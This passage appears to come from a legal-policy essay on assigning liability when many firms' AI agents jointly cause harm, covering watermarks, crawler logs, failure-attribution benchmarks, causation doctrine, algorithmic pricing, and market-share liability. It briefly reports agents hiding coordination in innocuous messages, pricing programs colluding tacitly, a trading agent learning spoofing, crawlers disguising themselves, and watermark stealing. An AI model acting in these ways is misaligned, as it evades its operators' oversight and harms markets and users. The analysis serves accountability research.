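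Provenance marks show where a text or image came from. Some are signed notes in a file that record the tool that made the file, but a screenshot doesn't preserve them. Others are watermarks, which are patterns in the content. To watermark text, the developer's software slightly favors certain words according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can test whether those words appear too often to be chance. Unlike the AI-text detectors discussed earlier, a watermark can identify the developer, though usually not the operator, because all of a developer's customers get the same mark.

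Text watermarks are also fragile. A short review contains too few words for a reliable test, a second model can remove the pattern by paraphrasing the text, and people who run an open model on their own computers can switch the watermark off. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, spent less than $50 learning enough about a watermark to remove or forge it. A court should therefore want other evidence before relying on a watermark.

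Network records are the most common of these and perhaps the easiest to falsify. A website's log lists the time of each request, the address it came from, and the name the visiting program gives itself. The website's owner, or a company such as Cloudflare that delivers its pages, holds the log. A crawler's operator can send requests through other people's addresses and give the crawler the name of an ordinary browser.

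In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of crawling websites that had barred crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, barred crawlers from them, and then asked Perplexity's service about them, which answered in detail. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it millions of daily requests from an outside browser service. Both companies had technical staff and fresh logs, yet they still disagreed about who had made the requests. A small website suing two years later would find this much harder to prove.

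In late 2026 the law required few of these records. Srinivasan, writing in June, found no legal mandate for tracing actions across agents. Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January, is guidance rather than law. The EU's AI Act provides for automatic logs in high-risk systems and requires operators to keep them for at least six months. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules beyond August 2026. Those rules cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they exclude most coding agents, shopping agents and crawlers.

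Some marking rules require AI-generated content to identify its provider. Since September 2025, China has required providers to put their name or a code in the metadata of AI-generated files. A California law that takes effect in August 2026 requires large developers to embed a hidden notice naming the provider in images, video and audio, but not in text. The EU's marking rule covers text, but the mark only has to show that the content is artificial, which isn't enough for a plaintiff to identify whose system made it.

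US law imposes no general duty to keep network logs. But a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, so a victim who complains early has a better chance of finding them.

### Experiments on finding the agent at fault

Suppose a court does obtain a complete log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well AI models can read such a log and identify the agent that caused a failure. They built their test, called Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 systems. In each, a team of agents had tried and failed to answer a question, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total deciding which agent was responsible and at which step. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers.

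The experts looked for the "decisive error" in a failed run. An agent's mistake was decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps adjusted to the change. This is the but-for test applied to one line of a log. If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts as the decisive error.

A model that read the whole log at once identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases on average. Random guessing would have been right in 12 percent of cases for the hand-built team and 29 percent for the automatically generated ones. Reading one step at a time worked better for finding the right step, but succeeded only 14.2 percent of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

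Later methods do much better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace a failure back through the information that each step reused. They select up to four suspected errors and have a model judge whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. This method identified the right agent in 74.1 percent of the hand-built cases and 66.7 percent of the others. It identified the right step in 32.8 percent of the hand-built cases and 50 percent of the others. Over all 184 cases, it identified the right agent about 69 percent of the time and the right step about 45 percent of the time. These scores used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method, but the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

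Such a method would be less useful as evidence than even the 69 percent figure suggests. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model named the right agent in 59.8 percent of the hand-built cases but the right step in only 6.9 percent. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong step, and an expert witness who did the same would be open to challenge under cross-examination.

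The tests also have flaws. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step, without reading the log, was correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data. They also replayed 596 failures of a single customer-service agent and found only 66 (11 percent) in which they could confirm a step after which success was impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early.

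A larger test, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes about what caused a failure by using planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. But the planted errors can be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a simple classifier that read one step at a time and found the error in 95 to 100 percent of runs from two of the systems. A high score on those runs may therefore only mean that a method recognizes odd wording.

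Two findings would help anyone writing a logging rule. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5 percent, on the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), when investigators had full records, including what each agent received and produced. This supports Srinivasan's demand that logs include instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out faults in the surrounding equipment before blaming an agent. In the website case, they would examine the database first.

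### Why the methods fail for parallel agents

All these experiments involve agents in a single run, which leaves a single log. Liao and colleagues, like the original Who&When team, assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. *CoLFA* (2026), a method from November, also starts from one chronological record. Four hundred unconnected companies would have four hundred logs, with different clocks and formats, and no log would cover the whole outage.

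Merging the logs would not solve the problem, because the definition of a decisive error fails on threshold harms just as the but-for test does. In the earlier server example, all five agents' requests would be decisive, and under the rule that picks the earliest, the blame would fall on whichever agent happened to ask first. With the sixth agent added, no request would be decisive. The method is also designed to find a mistake, and none of these agents made one.

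A court also could not be certain that the agents were acting independently. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look ordinary, even to someone who sees them all.

Zhang and colleagues found that even methods that were poor at individual cases could identify the agent that failed most often in the hand-built team, and this result may still carry over to diffuse harms. A claim over a diffuse harm involves thousands of small events, and a court may only need to know roughly how many came from each firm. Individual errors matter less for that purpose, as long as they do not consistently shift blame to the same firm.

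### Mapping the links among firms

Mukherjee and Chang's Operational Agency Graph does not require a single log. It is a diagram with one node for each person, company and AI agent involved, and arrows showing who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label for the kind of influence, such as a design choice or a user's instruction, and a weight of heavy, moderate or light.

The weight given to an AI system's part in the harm depends on what its design directed it to pursue, what harm it or its makers could have predicted, and how good its safeguards were. These factors stand in for intent, foreseeability and care, which courts normally look for in a person.

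In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy copyrighted material on a large scale. Suppose the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly, ignored its logged warnings about copyright, and installed a weak filter. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot would then be heavy, while the arrow from a user who innocently asked for a report would be light. The AI agents have nodes too, but liability passes through them to the people and companies behind them.

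If three hundred of the companies used the same developer's model, a graph of the website outage would show three hundred lines leading back to one node. A judge would see at once that the developer might matter more than any single operator.

The weights are less helpful because they are qualitative judgments, so opposing experts could draw the same graph and disagree about the weight of every arrow. They depend on design documents and internal logs, which a plaintiff usually gets only after suing someone. They also mix blame with causation. A reckless company that sent ten requests could get a heavy arrow, while a careful company that sent a quarter of all the traffic got a light one. And because the court weighs each arrow separately, it can't tell from four hundred light arrows whether the database would have survived without fifty of them.

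### When tracing fails

If nobody can connect particular actions to particular firms, a court can still ask how much activity each firm was responsible for. Four kinds of figures might be available, usually through a subpoena or a regulator's demand.

| Figure | Who has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Developers and operators | Prices differ, and free or open models may bring in no revenue |
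| Usage, such as the amount of text generated | Developers that run models for customers | No central record exists for models that people run themselves |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and data centers | It includes training and unrelated work |
| Traffic | Website owners and delivery networks | Disguised programs distort the count |

Sales and usage figures can lead to different divisions of the harm. Suppose two developers' models wrote all of the fake reviews. Developer A earns 80 percent of their combined revenue because it sells expensive coding agents. Developer B's cheap model produces 70 percent of their combined text. Dividing the harm by sales would assign most of it to A, and dividing it by usage would assign most of it to B, but neither figure would show whose customers wrote the reviews. A narrower figure would be better, such as the number of short product reviews each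 model produced in the month when the fakes surged. Whether a court may use such figures to divide damages between the firms is a separate legal question.

Request volumes are far more informative for the overloaded website. Its users log in, so the owner can already list each company's requests minute by minute, and those requests overloaded the database. The owner would still have to adjust the count, since a request that starts an hour of tests uses much more capacity than one that opens a single file.

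## Deciding who counts as a legal cause

Request counts show how much each company's agents did, but a judge still has to decide whether a company that sent a tenth of the requests, or a four-hundredth, was a legal cause of the outage.

Suppose ten companies each run one agent on a shared service. Each agent adds one unit of load, and the service fails when the load reaches seven units. All ten agents run at once, and the service fails. As with the six agents on the 20-unit server, none of them is a but-for cause, because the load would still be nine units without any one of them. Yet the service would have stayed up if four of them had not run.

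Judges met this problem long before computers, and they have four main substitutes for the but-for test.

### Membership of a sufficient set

The *Restatement of Torts* is a summary of US tort law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not binding, but courts often adopt its rules. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* quotes the two relevant sections of the newest version, the Restatement Third. Section 26 is the but-for test. Under Section 27, when several acts occur together and each would have been a but-for cause if the others had not happened, every one of them counts as a cause. The usual example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed.

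Read literally, section 27 doesn't cover the ten agents, because each one alone adds one unit, which the service can easily handle. But the official comments apply the section more broadly. In one of their illustrations, three people lean on a parked car, which rolls off a mountain. Any two of them could have moved it, but one alone could not, and all three count as causes.

The legal scholar Richard Wright turned this idea into a test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). An act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the harm. To apply this to agent A, the judge looks for a group of agents that would have brought the service down with A but not without it. A and any six others form such a group, because they add seven units with A and six without it. There are 84 of these groups, and one is enough. The same is true of the other nine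 agents, so all ten companies are causes.

That seems the right result, though the Supreme Court in *Paroline* described tests of this kind as a sort of legal fiction. The test has a practical problem when loads vary. An agent that adds a hundredth of a unit is a cause if the loads of some group of other agents add up to just under seven. Among four hundred companies, such a group will almost always exist, so nearly everyone who sent a request counts as a cause.

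### Substantial factor and contribution to risk

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. This test usually gives the same answer as the but-for test, but it also covers causes that operate together. The leading case on many small contributions is the California Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997).

Charles Rutherford worked for 40 years at a naval shipyard, where he breathed dust from many brands of asbestos insulation. He sued nineteen makers and distributors before dying of lung cancer in 1988. Nearly all of them settled, which left Owens-Illinois, whose insulation the shipyard had used heavily in the 1940s and 1950s. Nobody could tell whose fibers had started the cancer, and scientists did not know whether a single fiber starts such a cancer or every exposure adds to it.

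The court decided that the family didn't have to prove this. They had to show, as a matter of reasonable medical probability, that the company's product was a substantial factor in the total dose Rutherford inhaled, and therefore in his risk of cancer. To count as substantial, the contribution only had to be more than negligible or theoretical.

Each of the ten agents supplied a tenth of the load, which a jury would almost certainly find more than negligible, so all ten companies are again causes. The reasoning about risk may fit a real server better than it fits this simplified example, because real load changes from minute to minute. A company whose agents send steady traffic all day makes a failure more likely, even if nobody can match its requests to a particular minute of the outage.

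Still, the court wrote its rule about risk for asbestos-related cancer, where biology makes ordinary proof impossible. A software company would reply that engineers understand how a database becomes overloaded, so there is no scientific gap to justify a relaxed rule. The claimant would answer that the but-for test fails here even when all the facts are known.

### Shifting the burden of proof

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet came from only one gun, and Summers could not prove whose. The California Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so the court held each liable for the whole injury. Otherwise both might have escaped liability, leaving Summers with no remedy.

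This rule does little for the ten-agent case because it concerns a harm that one of several wrongdoers caused, whereas the outage needed at least seven agents. If a judge did shift the burden of proof, every company could meet it by showing that the service would have failed even without its agent. No single agent would then be a but-for cause, and all ten companies would escape liability.

The second ruling in *Summers*, on dividing damages, is more useful. If several wrongdoers caused a harm and nobody can prove how much each contributed, they have to divide the damages among themselves, and the victim does not lose the claim. So a claimant who establishes by some other rule that ten companies are causes may not have to prove each company's share.

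The forty trading firms seem closer to the hunting case, since only one firm's agent posted the false notice about a bank, but the other thirty-nine may have done nothing wrong. The California Supreme Court explained in *Rutherford* how much the hunting case had depended on its facts. Both possible culprits were in court, both had been equally careless, and one of them had certainly caused the entire injury. The number of possible culprits matters too. In the California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), about 200 companies had made the drug DES and only five were before the court, so quite possibly none of the five had made the pills in question. The judges thought it unfair to make each of them prove its innocence, so they extended *Summers* differently, basing liability on market share.

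### Acting in concert

If two drivers race on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, both are liable. The claimant doesn't have to show that the other driver's car touched anyone, because the two acted together.

Section 876 of the Restatement Second, the previous version, sets out three ways for one person to become liable for another's wrong. The first is to act with the other person under a common plan, for which a tacit understanding is enough. The second is to know that the other person is breaching a duty and to give them substantial help or encouragement. The third is to give substantial help toward a wrongful result while breaching a duty of one's own.

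The women who sued in *Sindell* made this argument. They said the drug companies had relied on one another's tests, taken advantage of one another's marketing and sold the same formula. The California Supreme Court replied that this did not amount to a shared plan to test badly or to leave out warnings, and that the formula was a scientific constant any maker would have used.

None of the ten companies is liable on this basis, since they never dealt with one another. Building all their agents on one developer's model probably wouldn't change that, for much the same reason that the shared formula didn't matter. The result would be different if the companies had planned together to flood the service. The case is harder if the agents settle on a joint plan without their operators' knowledge. Section 876 is about what people planned, knew and did, and it is unclear whether a judge would treat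 an agent's plan as its operator's.

### Trivial contributions

Under the sufficient-set test, a hobbyist whose agent sent a single request could be a legal cause of a $15 million outage. Section 36 of the Restatement Third prevents this by excluding anyone who made only a trivial contribution to the set. The exclusion applies only when the harm would have happened anyway, so the hobbyist can still be liable if the outage wouldn't have happened without that request. California similarly excludes anyone who played only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part in the harm.

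In the ten-agent case, nobody's contribution is trivial. But suppose four hundred companies each sent an equal share of the traffic, or 0.25 percent. If the judge treats any share under 1 percent as trivial, all four hundred companies escape liability and the victims recover nothing. This outcome becomes more likely as a harm is spread among more contributors.

There is no fixed percentage that a contribution must reach to count as a legal cause. The jury in *Rutherford* found Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent at fault, and the award against it stood. The company had to pay $177,047 of the family's economic losses, far more than 1.2 percent of them, because California lets a victim collect such losses from any liable defendant. Fault is not the same as share of dose, so this doesn't establish that 1 percent of the traffic would be enough. But the California Supreme Court warned against putting too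 much emphasis on the word "substantial", which some defendants had used to escape liability for harm they had plainly caused.

The company's own medical expert had testified that a very light exposure could be almost insignificant in the context of very heavy ones. That is a sensible reason to excuse a small contributor when there are large ones left to pay, but it doesn't apply when every contributor is small. A judge could therefore excuse small contributors only if those who remain account for nearly all of the harm. If ten companies sent 95 percent of the traffic and 390 sent the rest, the 390 would be excused, but if all 400 sent the same amount, none would be. Some reading like this seems necessary if the exclusion is to apply to diffuse harms at all.

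### The Los Angeles smog suit

A court may accept that the defendants as a group did harm and still refuse to hear the case, as the California Court of Appeal did in *Diamond v. General Motors Corp.* (1971).

Roger Diamond, representing himself, sued on behalf of everyone who lived or owned property in Los Angeles County, a class of 7,119,184 people. He named 293 companies and municipalities as defendants, including carmakers, oil refiners and power plant owners, and left room for 1,000 more whose names he didn't know. He asked for billions of dollars and an order to stop polluting the air. The trial judge dismissed the suit before hearing any evidence, and the appeals court agreed.

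The main reason on damages was that every claim was different. Whether smog had injured a resident depended on that person's health, job and address, and each defendant was entitled to a separate decision on its liability. With 293 defendants, there were about two billion pairings of a resident and a defendant. The residents' interests also differed, since many depended on the industries Diamond wanted to restrain.

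The court observed that immediate compliance with an order to stop polluting would have closed most of the county's industry. Diamond admitted that he would settle for less, but then someone had to decide how much to cut pollution and how soon. Congress and the California legislature had already given that task to specialized agencies. Diamond thought the agencies' rules were too weak but didn't allege that anyone had broken them, and the court would not write stricter ones.

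In dismissing the case, the court said that Los Angeles residents could still sue individually over their own injuries, and it cited earlier cases in which people had won substantial sums for pollution damage. It did not rule that smog had no legal cause. A federal court dismissed a similar class action over car emissions that June, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chicago, City of v. General Motors Corp* (1971). The federal court found that the city could not adequately represent all the Chicago residents in its class, because some of them, such as car dealers, would have lost business if the city had won.

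How much *Diamond* would hinder an AI claim depends on the harm. An outage affects every user of a website during the same three hours and is recorded in one log, so the fact of injury is largely common to all of them. The website's owner could also sue alone for its own loss. Claims about information look much more like the smog claim, because the effect of a million AI-written pages depends on who read them and what they already believed. The court's deference to regulators applies less easily to AI. Los Angeles had an agency that set emissions limits, but in most places nobody limits the combined load that AI agents may put on a shared service. A judge might still say that only a legislature can set such a limit.

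### Fault without a careless firm

All of these substitutes assume that the defendant did something wrong. The hunters fired carelessly, and the asbestos products were defective. The ten companies stayed within their limits, so being a cause of the harm isn't enough to make any of them liable.

Suppose the service's owner had warned customers about heavy load that morning and asked them to postpone anything that could wait. Seven of the companies had urgent work. The other three had no urgent work but ignored the warning, so a judge could call them careless. They would reply that the other seven companies' agents were enough to bring the service down, so the careless companies are not a but-for cause even as a group.

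An older Restatement rule, which the California Supreme Court quoted in *Summers*, helps a little. When a careless act and an innocent force operate together, and each alone would have caused the harm, a jury may still find the careless act a substantial factor. But three units of load are not enough to cause a failure on their own, so the claimant would have to rely on the sufficient-set test and count the innocent agents as part of the set. Each careless company is then a cause, though a judge might hesitate to make three companies pay for an outage that would have happened without them.

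### Intent and agreement in markets

Proving carelessness is often not enough to win a claim about market conduct. The London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, which US commodities law defines as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it. A trading agent might learn by trial and error that placing and canceling large orders is profitable. Its effect on the market may be the same as Sarao's, but its operator may never have intended to cancel any orders.

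Price-fixing law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on the subject, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, so a claimant must show some kind of agreement. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, pricing programs raised prices without any agreement or messages.

So far, judges have considered the easier case of competitors who use the same vendor's software. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip complained that the owners all used GuestRev, a program that recommends room prices. Its maker had advertised that hotels accepted the recommendations 90 percent of the time. But the owners had bought their licenses separately over about a decade, starting in 2004, and the guests did not allege that the program used one hotel's confidential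 data to advise another. On appeal, they also dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the program's advice.

That left the individual contracts between each hotel owner and the software company, which the guests argued had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers the western states, rejected this argument because a claimant has to show that an agreement restrained competition, and nothing in these contracts limited any hotel's freedom to compete. The court refused to add up separate lawful contracts into one unlawful restraint, which is what many people suing over diffuse harm would ask a judge to do.

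US antitrust agencies had urged a broader view, arguing that when a vendor invites competitors to act collectively and they sign up, this can be a violation even without a direct agreement among the competitors (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The American Antitrust Institute (2025) asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused in December 2025 (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*), and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). The decision therefore stands, but only in the western states.

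Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached the opposite result in *Cornish-Adebiyi*, a similar case about casino hotels. Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* attributes the difference largely to the guests' allegation that the software continuously analyzed each hotel's private prices and occupancy together with its competitors'. The court did not require the guests to explain exactly how it did this before they had seen any internal documents.

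The largest dispute of this kind involved RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and that a federal court in Tennessee has now approved the settlements, according to a filing of October 15, 2026. The settlement fund is $359,925,000. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right. The case therefore leaves no ruling on whether the landlords had a legal agreement. The dispute is not quite over, because a group of states maintains that RealPage's separate settlement with the federal government does not end their own claims, according to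 Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

The fund is less than a tenth of the $3.8 billion that the Council of Economic Advisers estimated tenants had lost in 2023 alone, although the two figures may not cover the same buildings. These renters had a relatively strong case because their landlords all used one vendor and allegedly pooled private data. A claimant's case is weaker when competitors share software but no data, as in *Gibson*, and weaker still when every seller runs its own agent that learns only from public prices. In that last situation, current US law may provide no claim for price-fixing even if an economist can prove the exact overcharge. To cover it, a legislature would have to prohibit a pricing practice or its effect, whether or not the sellers had an agreement.

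### California's AB 316

A company might try to avoid questions of fault and intent by blaming the AI itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The law was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found one defendant, Air Canada, that had tried this argument, and none that had won with it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt $812.02.

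Business groups feared that judges would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this concern by preserving every other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that an earlier draft did not reduce what a claimant has to prove, and the final text doesn't either.

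AB 316 changes very little in the ten-agent case. It bars each company from arguing that its agent decided by itself to run that morning. But each company may still contest causation by showing that the service would have failed without its agent, argue that it could not have foreseen nine other agents arriving at the same moment, and blame the other nine companies or the owner who provided too little capacity.

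The law also leaves a gap when systems from several firms interact. Suppose Company X's purchasing agent and Company Y's sales agent react to each other so fast that they drive up the price of a hospital's supplies. X cannot blame its own agent. It can present evidence that Y was at fault, but not that Y's agent was, because the law refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and the agent is neither. If both companies tested their agents properly and neither could have predicted how the agents would interact, the hospital has no negligence claim against either company, even though neither can blame its software.

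## Dividing liability by market share

A claimant who can show that many firms did wrong may be unable to prove which one injured her. Market-share liability addresses this by making each maker of a harmful product pay in proportion to its share of the market. The California Supreme Court introduced the rule in *Sindell* (1980) for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES. Some lawyers now want to apply it to AI, although courts have rarely used it for products other than DES.

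### The DES cases

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a drug that imitates the hormone estrogen. British researchers invented it in the 1930s and never patented it, so any company could make it. From 1947 to 1971, between 1.5 and 3 million women took it during pregnancy to prevent miscarriages. Then researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ended that use of the drug.

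One of the daughters was Therese Collins, whose suit led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984). Her mother took DES in 1957 and remembered a little white pill, smaller than an aspirin, but not where she had bought it. In 1975, when Collins was 17, a surgeon removed her uterus and part of her vagina. At least 120 companies had sold pills of the strength her mother took around the time of the pregnancy, and estimates of how many made DES over the years range from about 200 to about 300. Every brand had the same chemical formula, so pharmacists often dispensed whichever they had in stock. By the time the cancers appeared, some makers no longer existed and many records were gone.

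Most of the early suits failed because the women could not identify the manufacturer. In 1978 a law student, Naomi Sheiner, proposed in the *Fordham Law Review* that the manufacturers should divide the damages according to their sales. The California court took up the idea two years later.

### What *Sindell* requires

The five companies before the court in *Sindell* were a small fraction of the firms that made DES, but the majority used market share, rather than the number of companies, to estimate the chance that the responsible company had been sued. The claimant said that Eli Lilly and five or six other firms had made 90 percent of the DES on the market. If she proved that and sued them all, there would be only a 10 percent chance that the responsible company was missing from the case.

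The majority helped her mainly because she had done nothing wrong and the makers had allegedly been careless. The makers had also contributed to the lack of proof by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear. They could insure against the cost or add it to their prices, and the prospect of paying would encourage them to test their drugs.

A claim under the rule has four steps.

1. The claimant shows that all the defendants made the drug to an identical formula, and that she cannot identify the maker through no fault of her own.
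2. She sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken.
3. The burden of proof then passes to the makers. Any company that proves it could not have made the pills drops out, as one did by showing that it had not started making DES until after the claimant was born.
4. Each remaining company pays the percentage of the damages that matches its market share. It may also bring other makers into the case.

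The court did not say how large a substantial share is, though Sheiner had suggested 75 to 80 percent. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc.* (1985), the claimant sued only one maker, Squibb, which she said was the country's second-largest seller of DES, with 10 percent of sales. The California Supreme Court ruled that this share was too small, because there was a 90 percent chance that another company had made the pills.

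The next dispute was over who bears the missing makers' share. The California Supreme Court's *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) dealt with at least 69 suits, in which a typical complaint named 170 or more companies. The court made liability several only, so a company never pays more than its own share. It reasoned that letting a victim collect everything from one small maker would base that maker's payment on its wealth, when the rule was meant to match each company's payments to the harm its pills had done.

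Suppose a woman's damages are $1 million. She sues Company A, with 40 percent of the market, Company B, with 25 percent, and Company C, with 15 percent. The makers of the other 20 percent have closed or cannot be sued. Under *Brown*, she collects $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000, for a total of $800,000, and bears the other $200,000 herself. The court in *Brown* also rejected the plaintiffs' proposal to scale up the shares of the companies being sued until they covered the full amount, which here would have raised A's payment to $500,000.

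*Brown* makes *Murphy* hard to defend. Under *Brown*, no company pays more than its share, so Squibb would owe 10 percent of the damages whether it was the only maker in court or one of fifty. When the claimants pointed this out, the court replied that the substantial-share requirement reduces the injustice of making a company disprove its involvement. But few companies can disprove their involvement, no matter how many others are in court. The requirement could end the case for an AI claimant who can find only one or two of the firms involved.

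### How other states changed the rule

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), the New York Court of Appeals faced nearly 500 pending suits and wanted a rule that judges could apply to all of them. It adopted a single national market because California had spent years trying to calculate shares for smaller areas before settling on national figures. It also refused to release a company that could prove it had not made a particular woman's pills, because it based liability on the risk each company had created for the public as a whole. On that view, a company whose pills had a memorable shape had behaved no better than the rest and deserved no windfall.

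Judge Milton Mollen disagreed with this part of the decision. He would have released companies that proved their innocence and made the others jointly and severally liable, so that the women recovered in full. The majority answered that a tiny company might then have to pay for every DES injury in the state merely because its pill looked ordinary.

In *Collins*, Wisconsin's judges had already based liability on each company's contribution to the risk instead, because they thought the surviving records made it nearly impossible to calculate market shares fairly. A woman there needs to sue only one company that sold the type of DES her mother took, and may recover all her damages from it. If there are several defendants, the jury divides the damages by fault. It considers market share, along with whether each company tested the drug, led the effort to get it approved, warned anyone, or kept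 selling it once it should have known of the danger.

The rules give quite different results in the earlier example if Company C can prove that its pills were red and the woman's mother took white ones.

| State | Company C | The missing 20 percent | Market | Woman receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Pays nothing | The woman bears it | National, after trying smaller areas | $650,000 |
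| New York | Pays $150,000 | The woman bears it | National | $800,000 |
| Wisconsin | Pays nothing | A and B bear it | Only one factor for the jury | $1,000,000 |

The California figure assumes that the court leaves the shares of A and B unchanged when C drops out.

Under Washington's rule, which the New York Court of Appeals also described, a company's liability can depend on its sales records. The rule presumes that the companies left in the case have equal shares that add up to 100 percent. A company can reduce its share by proving what it sold, and those without proof make up the difference. If A proves its 40 percent share and B has lost its files, B pays $600,000 instead of $250,000, unless the two can prove how much the missing makers sold.

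The geographic size of the market matters just as much. A company that sold 30 percent of the DES in one state and almost none elsewhere would pay 30 percent of a local victim's damages under a state market, but perhaps 1 percent under a national one. The New York judges, who chose a national market, admitted that each company's liability would not match the harm it had caused in New York.

### Liability without proof of causing this injury

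Justice Frank Richardson, writing for the three dissenters on the seven-member California Supreme Court in *Sindell*, objected that a company could now have to pay although it was "much more likely than not" that it had nothing to do with the injury. A company with 10 percent of the market has only a 10 percent chance of having made the drug that caused a given woman's cancer, and in an ordinary case a claimant who could prove no more than that would lose. The company has no better records than the woman does, so in practice shifting the burden of proof to the company decides the question in her favor.

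Richardson also thought the rule treated these women better than other victims. Someone injured by a known company gets nothing if that company is bankrupt, whereas a DES claimant could choose a group of solvent companies to sue. He expected liability to fall on whichever makers a California court had jurisdiction over. He also worried that companies would stop developing drugs if they might have to pay, a generation later, for harm they couldn't have foreseen. He would have left the matter to the legislature.

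*Brown* later answered the complaint about bankrupt and unreachable companies by leaving their shares with the victim. The reply to the main objection is that a company pays about the same total as it would if every pill could be traced. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm, and one company sold a fifth of the pills. If pharmacies had kept perfect records, the company would have been the sole defendant in about 200 cases and paid about $200 million. Under market-share liability, it's a defendant in all 1,000 cases and pays $200,000 in each, for a total of $200 million.

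This is a good answer to the charge that the companies are paying too much. It works only if every pill carries the same risk, there are many cases, and courts all apply the same rule, which state courts did not. It also doesn't answer part of Richardson's objection, because the fact that a company has paid the right total doesn't show that it owes this particular woman anything. New York's judges more or less conceded the point when they stopped tying liability to causation in each case.

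Dividing liability by market share does not work for a single event, because no later cases will even out the errors. If each of the forty trading firms paid a fortieth of the depositors' losses after one firm's agent posted the false notice about a bank, the firm responsible would pay far too little and the other thirty-nine would pay for something they did not do. The DES makers had also all sold the drug that the women said was defective, while most of the trading firms may have run agents that worked properly.

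### Why courts mostly stopped at DES

The New York judges called DES "a singular case", and the highest courts of Missouri and Iowa had refused to adopt any such rule even for DES. Rostron, in *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004), found only a handful of reported cases that had applied market-share liability to other products. Those cases involved mineral spirits, the gasoline additive MTBE, a childhood vaccine, blood-clotting proteins and asbestos brake pads.

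Courts usually refuse to divide liability by market share because the product is not fungible, meaning interchangeable. Rostron criticizes them for rarely defining the term and separates three meanings: products may serve the same purpose, look the same, or carry the same risk per unit. DES pills all served the same purpose, but they came in many colors, shapes and sizes. Similar purpose and appearance only help to explain why a victim cannot identify the maker. Equal risk justifies dividing liability by sales, because if every pill carried the same risk, a company that sold 5 percent of the pills did about 5 percent of the harm.

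In *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett* (2005), the Wisconsin Supreme Court extended the *Collins* rule to white lead carbonate, a paint pigment. Steven Thomas had lived as a child in two Milwaukee rental houses built in 1900 and 1905, when lead paint was common. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, the landlords' insurers had already paid him about $325,000 before he sued the companies that had made lead pigment, or their successors. The companies objected that pigment differed significantly from one maker to another, but the majority applied the rule anyway. A dissenting judge warned that some companies might now pay for an injury they "could not have caused", and noted that no other state allowed this for lead paint.

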